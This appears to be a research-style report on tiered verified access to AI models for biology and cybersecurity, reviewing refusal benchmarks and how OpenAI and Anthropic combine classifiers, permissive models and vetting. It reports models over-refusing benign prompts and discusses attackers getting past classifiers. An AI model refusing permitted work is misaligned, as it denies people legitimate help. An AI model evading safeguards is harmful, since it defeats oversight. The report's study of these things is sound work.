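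J has its own drawback for judging tiers, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. A verified researcher might have good reason to ask for a protein that binds to a toxin, since it could be the start of a treatment. Comparing refusal rates on dual-use and explicitly harmful prompts is more useful. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% of dual-use prompts and 96.0% of explicitly harmful ones, and Nemotron 3 Super refused 6.8% and 89.3%. Since both sets use dangerous targets from the same pool, the name of the pathogen or toxin cannot account for the difference.

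The released models were selective within biology without being given any credential. But the harmful prompts state their purpose openly, which an attacker would be unlikely to do. As in the experiments on political propaganda, the prompts themselves contained the information the model needed to tell them apart.

The Claude models' refusals depended on the task as well as the target. Anthropic's four models together refused 10.1% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 83.6% of those about designing an enzyme. For borderline targets, they refused every prompt in seven kinds of task but only 35.0% of those that asked for analysis scripts. Some part of Anthropic's service evidently distinguishes between working on pathogen data and designing pathogen proteins.

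Counting refusals also misses answers that give only part of what the user wanted. Weidener and colleagues call an answer partially compliant if it addresses the task but leaves out substantive elements and adds caveats. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such answers to 64.3% of dual-use prompts and full answers to 16.2%. DeepSeek R1 refused none and partially complied with 36.2%. Nine models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and partially complied with at least a tenth.

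The researchers did not grade how useful or dangerous the answers were, so the partial answers might be the safe, limited help that OpenAI's safe-completions method aims for, or they might be complete protocols with a disclaimer attached. Tiered access could matter a great deal for these models even though they rarely refuse, because a verified researcher might need what a partial answer omits.

### Whether context changes the answer

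Tiered access requires a model to answer the same question differently depending on facts about the user. Weidener and colleagues tested a simple version of this on 36 of their prompts by adding a system prompt that said the user was a credentialed biomedical researcher at a regulated institution and the questions were part of approved research.

Even with a statement vouching for the user, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still refused every borderline and dual-use prompt. Their refusals of benign prompts rose from 41.7% to 61.7% in Sonnet and from 91.7% to 100% in Opus. This increase may be partly chance, since the researchers used only 12 benign prompts, repeated five times each, but the statement did not reduce refusals in either model. Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro refused almost nothing without the statement, so it had few refusals to remove.

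A different system prompt, which told the model to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop a harmful biological agent, raised Nova Pro's refusal rate from 0.6% to 86.7%. The Claude models' refusal rates hardly changed. In this experiment, Anthropic's API returned most of their refusals as content-filter blocks, which would explain why changing the instructions made so little difference.

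Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) provide more general evidence on context in *Blind Refusal*. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help breaking rules. In the control cases, the rule is fair and the user has no good reason to break it. In the others, the rule is unjust, the authority has no right to impose it, or the circumstances justify an exception. One of their examples is a traveller who climbs through a friend's window to fetch a passport before a flight, when the friend cannot be reached but would happily agree.

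They gave these requests to 18 model configurations, including versions of Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4. A separate language model marked a case as dual-use if a helpful answer would require knowledge that is dangerous on its own, such as how to bypass computer security.

| Type of case | Helped without a good reason | Helped with a good reason | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 40.4% | 33.3 points |
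| Dual-use | 2.8% | 12.0% | 9.2 points |

In percentage points, a good reason increased help much less in dual-use cases than in ordinary ones. The relative difference was smaller, with help becoming almost six times as common in ordinary cases and about four times as common in dual-use ones. The models therefore responded somewhat to context even when the knowledge was dangerous, but they very rarely helped in dual-use cases without a good reason, and with one they still declined in seven cases out of eight.

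The cases with a good reason used different stories from the cases without one, so something besides the reason may have affected the results. Pattison and colleagues also warn that their dual-use label, which covers 57.4% of the cases with a good reason, may be too broad. If it is, the ordinary group contains mainly low-stakes requests, which would exaggerate the difference between the two rows. An unjust rule is also a different kind of context from professional authorisation, because a penetration tester with a signed contract isn't asking for an exception to any rule.

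Across ordinary and dual-use cases combined, Grok 4 helped 58.0% of users who had a good reason, while the GPT-5.4 models helped at most 10.8%. But Grok 4 also helped 33.5% of users who did not have a good reason, so its high rate came partly from general permissiveness.

Models also often discussed why the rule might not deserve to be followed, then refused anyway. This happened in 56.5% of refusals in cases where there was a good reason not to follow the rule, although human reviewers found that the automated judge counted too many responses as containing such a discussion. The pattern resembles the separation Zhao and colleagues found between judging harm and refusing. But a written discussion reveals little about which activations produced the refusal, and some models may have decided that the reason was insufficient.

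*Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) directly tested the effect of stating that cybersecurity work is authorised. The study ran Google's Gemma 4 31B as an agent that could read files and run commands over many steps. The agent attempted 30 small security tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or confirming that a patch blocked an attack, five times each. In one condition, the prompt included a statement that the work was local, authorised, defensive and confined to a sandbox.

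Gemma succeeded in one of 150 attempts without the statement and in none of 150 with it. On a subset of ten tasks, three other wordings of the statement also produced no successes in 50 attempts each. Gemma never refused in either condition, so the statement could hardly have helped by removing refusals. The model failed in other ways, such as reading the correct file and then naming the wrong function.

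A copy of Gemma that someone else had altered to refuse less succeeded in 14.0% of the attempts. The copy also did far better on ordinary coding tasks, solving 40.0% of one set where the official model solved none. David and Gervais therefore do not attribute the gain specifically to the effect of safety training on security work. Their experiment is weak evidence about authorisation, because permission cannot reduce refusals in a model that never refuses. It does show that removing refusals may not be enough to make a model useful to defenders.

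All of these experiments gave the context in ordinary text, which is a poor credential. The same models might respond quite differently to a credential that their provider had trained them to recognise.

### What outside tests can show about a model's inner workings

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* notes that outside testers often see a refusal as a block from the API, with little indication of whether the model or a safety classifier caused it. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, therefore ran some openly available classifiers by themselves on 33 disguised hazardous problems and 40 routine research tasks.

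This uncertainty matters most for the Claude results. The judges attributed 99.8% of the 2,223 refusals by Anthropic's models in the main *RefusalBench* test to safety policy. The researchers interpret the refusals as a property of Anthropic's whole service, which may include filters on the model's input or output. The 100% refusal rate on dual-use prompts is therefore poor evidence that Claude has a single internal concept of harm.

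Repeated tests can sometimes suggest where a refusal comes from. *BioTIER* retested four models on 2 July 2026 with the same prompts and scoring.

| Model | Risky prompts refused in May | Risky prompts refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

None of Gemini's refusals in May were blocks from the API, but almost all of them were in July. Google had probably added or changed a filter outside the model, and Gemini's answers to the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. A provider can therefore make a service considerably more selective without retraining the model, and it could also relax such a filter for particular accounts. The other changes mean that a result for "GPT-5.5" describes the service on a certain date and may be out of date within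 weeks.

Some evidence suggests that a model itself can be selective. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* introduces a test that pairs routine research with realistic tasks that conceal a biological hazard. Of the models LatchBio tested, a version of xAI's Grok 4.6 had the best combined score for completing the routine work and refusing the hazardous tasks. The company attributes this mainly to the model's intelligence and much less to input classifiers. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did significantly worse.

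If that attribution is right, a released model can recognise some hazards in work that looks legitimate without refusing the whole subject. It could do this with one general concept of harm or with many specific ones, and researchers could not tell which from its answers alone.

Outside testers could still measure whether a tier works by sending the same prompts through an ordinary account and a verified one and comparing the answers. If a biology tier is well designed, the model should answer many more of the 149 dual-use prompts in the *BioTIER* sets for the verified user, without answering any more of the 249 catastrophe prompts. Adding requests about malware and fraud would show whether the verified user also gets more help in other harm categories. None of the studies described here ran that comparison.

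## How OpenAI and Anthropic run their tiers

Outside testers often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a classifier around it, but OpenAI and Anthropic partly explain this when they describe their verified-user tiers. OpenAI relaxes classifiers for approved security users and has trained separate models for a smaller group. Anthropic mainly relaxes classifiers, which doesn't change the model's weights.

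### OpenAI's three levels in May 2026

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026. By May, OpenAI had three levels of access.

| Level | What changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Nothing; standard safeguards apply | General use, including ordinary programming |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Fewer refusals from classifiers | Code review, malware analysis, checking that a patch works |
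| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A model trained to be more permissive, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks on an organisation) and controlled tests of exploits |

For approved defenders, OpenAI still blocks credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on third-party systems. It also blocks techniques for hiding inside a system or keeping access to it.

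OpenAI published two requests with the answers given at different access levels. The first asked for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw in web software, with documentation. Users of standard GPT-5.5 sometimes saw a notice that the chat had been flagged for possible cybersecurity risk, with a link to the access programme. Otherwise the model declined to write the exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

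The notice seems to come from a classifier, and the polite refusal from the model's own safe-completions training. Relaxing the classifier would remove only the notice, so for the verified user to get the exploit, the model also had to stop refusing. OpenAI may tell the model that the user has approval, or it may run a slightly different version for these accounts. The standard model might also have written the exploit on some attempts if the classifier hadn't blocked it. OpenAI's description is consistent with all three explanations. The difference matters because, if OpenAI does tell the model about the approval, the middle level uses a credential much like those in the training experiments.

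The second request was to test the exploit on a live system at a placeholder address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to check systems the user's organisation owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber built tools to attack the live target, then tested them successfully on the practice server.

OpenAI chose these two examples, so they are little evidence of how often each level refuses. They do show a line within cybersecurity between an exploit that stays in the laboratory and one aimed at a live system. But the second request didn't include who owned the address or whether the owner had agreed to a test, so GPT-5.5-Cyber did not base its answer on evidence of consent in the request. At this level, OpenAI's ban on attacking third-party systems seems to depend heavily on vetting customers, agreeing on approved uses and monitoring what happens.

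### The missing comparison for GPT-5.5-Cyber

GPT-5.5-Cyber bears most directly on spillover because OpenAI trained it mainly to be more willing to help with security requests. OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5 and did not expect it to do better on every security test. Since the two models are similar in ability and differ mostly in how permissive they are about security, they are close to what a researcher would want for an experiment. The researcher could send both models the same requests about fraud, hate speech and pathogens, and see whether GPT-5.5-Cyber refused fewer of them.

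OpenAI's announcement compares the two only on security work. Mushtaq and colleagues trained small models to comply with cybersecurity requests, and those models then refused other kinds of requests less often. A similar change in GPT-5.5-Cyber could easily go unnoticed in use, because its users are few and mostly ask about security, and because separate classifiers could still block a dangerous biology request that the model itself would now answer. Checking for such a change would require comparing the two with those classifiers off, which only OpenAI can arrange.

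### Blue, Red and GPT-6 Cyber

In August 2026, OpenAI added the Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak, its security programme, and introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes the model as highly compliant for authorised vulnerability research. GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that it is built on GPT-6 Astra. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a few approved customers could use it at first, because of concern that it could greatly help attackers.

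According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*, an entry in a software directory, an organisation needs the Red tier and then a further approval for this model, and each request must carry the access value "daybreak_red". The value is public, so it presumably works only from an approved account. It may serve only to select which safeguards OpenAI's software applies, in which case the model never receives it.

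The purpose of the training has also changed. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as one trained to find and validate vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. In a penetration test, the scope is the set of systems and actions that the client has agreed to. A model that stays within it is selective within a category, since it will use a technique on one server but not on another. A general sense that hacking is harmful would be of little help, because the model has to compare each action with its instructions.

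This training could keep an agent from straying onto a neighbouring system during an honest test, which is a real danger when an agent works for hours without supervision. But because the researcher writes the scope, the training could not stop a dishonest customer from listing a stranger's server. That customer would also have a more powerful tool than before. TrustList reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting specified flaws in remote targets, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI raised its rating of the model's cybersecurity risk from High to Critical.

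### Anthropic's four classifier categories

Anthropic has published much more than OpenAI about where it sets its limits. When it re-released Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model, it described the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are trained to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, developing or spreading malware, evading security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
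| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

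Anthropic puts an activity in the prohibited category if it offers attackers far more than it offers defenders, is overtly criminal or contributes to very severe harm. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of these techniques, including evasion of security software. For instance, a red team needs to know whether its client's defences would notice a careful intruder. Anthropic still blocks these techniques because they are so common in real attacks.

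Anthropic accepts that, for high-risk dual-use requests, only the user's identity and authorisation separate legitimate work from an attack. It therefore blocks these requests on Fable 5, whether they come from penetration testers or intruders.

The line between high-risk and low-risk vulnerability research moves over time. Finding a flaw is high-risk if other widely available models could not find it, and low-risk otherwise. Anthropic makes a similar point in its draft scale for jailbreak severity. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, in December 2021, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

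The model behaves the same way in both cases, and only the circumstances outside it have changed. A harm signal fixed during training could not adjust to that change, so the provider would have to retrain the model or, more cheaply, the classifier. These categories are therefore partly a policy about current risks, and there is no reason to expect a matching set of directions inside the model.

Anthropic lists some harms that border on cybersecurity but fall outside these classifiers: fraud and scams without malware, game cheating and the theft of cryptocurrency. Separate classifiers block some of them. This makes it much easier to allow help in one category but not another, since Anthropic can relax its cyber classifiers for a customer and leave the others as they are. Anthropic can run several classifiers even if the model has only one concept of harm.

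### The safety margin

A classifier blocks some harmless requests and allows some dangerous ones, and Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary so that most of the mistakes are blocks. The harmless or low-risk requests that get blocked because they don't look clearly safe fall in what Anthropic calls the safety margin. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but annoys more customers. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

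Because of this margin, a block is weak evidence of what Anthropic considers harmful, and even weaker evidence of what the model treats as harmful. Anthropic might prefer to allow a blocked request to scan a public website, and Claude might have answered it. A similar margin could partly explain the high refusal rates for harmless biology requests in tests of Claude models.

It also gives Anthropic an easy way to help verified users. They are less likely to be attackers, so the company can accept a narrower margin for them without changing what it wants to prohibit. But narrowing the margin only restores harmless and low-risk work. To allow authorised exploit development, the company has to open the high-risk category while still blocking the prohibited one. That requires a classifier that can tell the two apart, and a penetration tester's request may look much like a criminal's.

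### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level, which covered some Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include the more capable Mythos models.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools, imitating known attackers | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
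| Who qualifies | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Penetration testing firms and in-house red teams | Teams that must test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers |
| Individuals | Yes | No | No |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

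Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos for securing critical software. Its members move to the Specialized tier, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic reviews each application for that tier with the US government. Even an applicant that runs a power grid must have authority to test such systems and must list the work that Red Team Access does not allow.

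Higher tiers require more evidence. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can offer a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. An in-house red team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This requirement comes closest to checking the consent that a prompt leaves out, but the team confirms its general practice only once, when it applies. Claude still has no independent evidence about the particular server being tested.

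In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. This list is shorter than the prohibited category for Fable 5. It omits malware development and evasion of security software, for example, and Red Team Access allows offensive tools and imitation of attackers, which can involve both. Verified teams may therefore be able to get help with some of what the public classifier always blocks. But the list only gives examples, so an activity missing from it is not necessarily allowed.

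The ban on stated malicious intent is the easiest of these rules to apply and probably the least useful against a careful attacker, who would not reveal their intent.

Anthropic also warns that, while it refines its safeguards, approved users may still meet "model refusals and classifier blocks" on work their tier allows. The wording suggests that Claude itself, as well as the classifiers, can refuse approved work. If Claude's refusals follow a general sense of harm, a verified penetration tester would run into it here. Anthropic does not give the rate for either kind of error, so it is unclear how often the model refuses approved work.

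### One set of weights behind Fable and Mythos

There is better evidence on how far Anthropic relies on classifiers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 to the public, but its *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that both are the same underlying model. The company attributes differences in their test scores to Fable's safeguards. On a test of scientific research, for instance, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

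So a company can treat verified users differently from the public while serving both the same weights. In its notice of the October tiers, Anthropic likewise promises "reduced blocking classifiers" and mentions no separate training for approved users. The company could still give the model different instructions for different accounts, but nothing suggests that it fine-tuned a permissive Claude, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber.

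The test scores also provide some evidence of how much the model refuses by itself. On a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. In designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos scored 85.1% and Opus without safeguards scored 82.6%. A model that declined most of these tasks could not have scored this well. Testers of earlier Claude models saw many refusals of protein-design prompts, mostly as blocks from Anthropic's API, so the classifiers may account for most refusals in this area.

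That inference is limited because it relies on ability scores. Testers may tell the model that the exercise is authorised, or choose targets that no model would refuse to attack. A user who plainly asks for an attack could get a very different response from the same weights.

If the inference is right, a single concept of harm would be a small obstacle to these tiers, because Anthropic mostly works around it. The model can help with exploits and proteins for anyone the classifiers let through, so the tiers would look the same to a customer whether the model's concept of harm was single or divided. The tiers are therefore good evidence that a company can set different limits for different users, but almost no evidence about whether the model's concept of harm has separable parts.

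The arrangement has a drawback for everyone else. If the model would answer a harmful request, an attacker only has to get past the classifier. Anthropic also uses other layers, including safety training and monitoring after the fact, but relying so heavily on the classifier makes more sense of a wide safety margin, which can block harmless requests from ordinary users.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect dangerous requests and outputs. It is unclear whether they read only text or also read Claude's activations, as the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* does. Their selectivity would depend on how Claude represents harm only if they read its activations.

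### Access for biology

Anthropic states that its cyber programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards and that those for other domains, such as biology, still apply in every tier. Its policy is therefore selective between categories.

Biology has had stricter treatment from the start. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, although it knew this would turn away many legitimate users. The system sends blocked queries to Opus 5 rather than refusing them. Opus 5 is less capable, so it can give a malicious user less help. A user's access therefore determines how capable the answering model is, as well as whether they get an answer.

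In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, the number of biology queries sent to the weaker model, Opus 5, fell by about 85%. Most of the reduction was in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

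The new classifier greatly changed what users could do, which shows how much of the original blocking was a safety margin. The result is weaker evidence that a classifier can be selective where a biology tier would need it to be, because questions about blood test results are fairly easy to separate from questions about virology. The 85% figure measures blocks avoided. Anthropic gives no matching figure for dangerous requests missed, though it reports checking that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research.

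Anthropic needed a tier for professional work. In August, it was setting one up with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. The resulting Life Sciences Verification Program gives life scientists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. It is separate from the cyber programme, so an organisation that needs both kinds of help must qualify for each.

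OpenAI's counterpart, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, has a smaller reach. It is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and plans. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weaponisation or other acute risks. The intended limit is similar to the one *BioTIER* sets for verified researchers.

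OpenAI does not explain the mechanism. A relaxed classifier could explain why the model now answers requests that used to be blocked. More detailed answers are harder to explain this way, because safe-completions trains the model itself to leave out operational detail. OpenAI may give the model different instructions for these customers, or use a differently trained model. If so, the biology programme relies more on the model's own judgement than Anthropic's tiers seem to.

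### What verification can establish about intent

Both companies check identity, employer and purpose, but none of these proves what a person will do with an answer. Anthropic says biology is especially difficult because legitimate work can require dangerous material. Makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know this and can present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

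Some of those attackers would have real qualifications. Anthropic cites the US intelligence community's judgement, in its 2026 threat assessment, that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in such a programme could have a doctorate, a laboratory and a publication record. Checking professional standing would keep out most amateurs, who may be the larger group, but would be much less effective against such a scientist.

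An honest institution can also employ someone dishonest. OpenAI asks applicants for biology access to attest that they have channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls on insider risk, such as periodic reviews of who has access. The approved uses, which include vaccine and drug development, genomics and laboratory support, are broad enough that a harmful request could fit under several of them. The institution's own supervisors therefore have to catch misuse that the project description doesn't reveal.

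The cyber programmes put similar effort into oversight after approval. Anthropic requires data retention by default to monitor for misuse, though it exempts some organisations, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time. By default, people also review the automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, does not yet support that review, so the programme is available there only to organisations with an exemption.

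Other rules protect the credential. Red Team users need phishing-resistant logins, and their employers must attest to background checks. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console has more users than it was approved for, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit, which discourages account sharing. In June 2026, OpenAI also began requiring stronger account security for individuals using its most permissive cyber models.

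Anthropic has another approach that relies less on vetting and on the model's refusals. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic therefore lets some customers use Mythos only through products that return a fixed kind of result, such as a suggested patch. Because the product's design gives customers no way to ask for an exploit, the limit holds even if the model would have written one.

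Claude Security scans a customer's code and returns a list of weaknesses, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Anthropic intends it for code the customer owns. But the list is dual-use help, because a customer who connected stolen code could learn from it where to attack.
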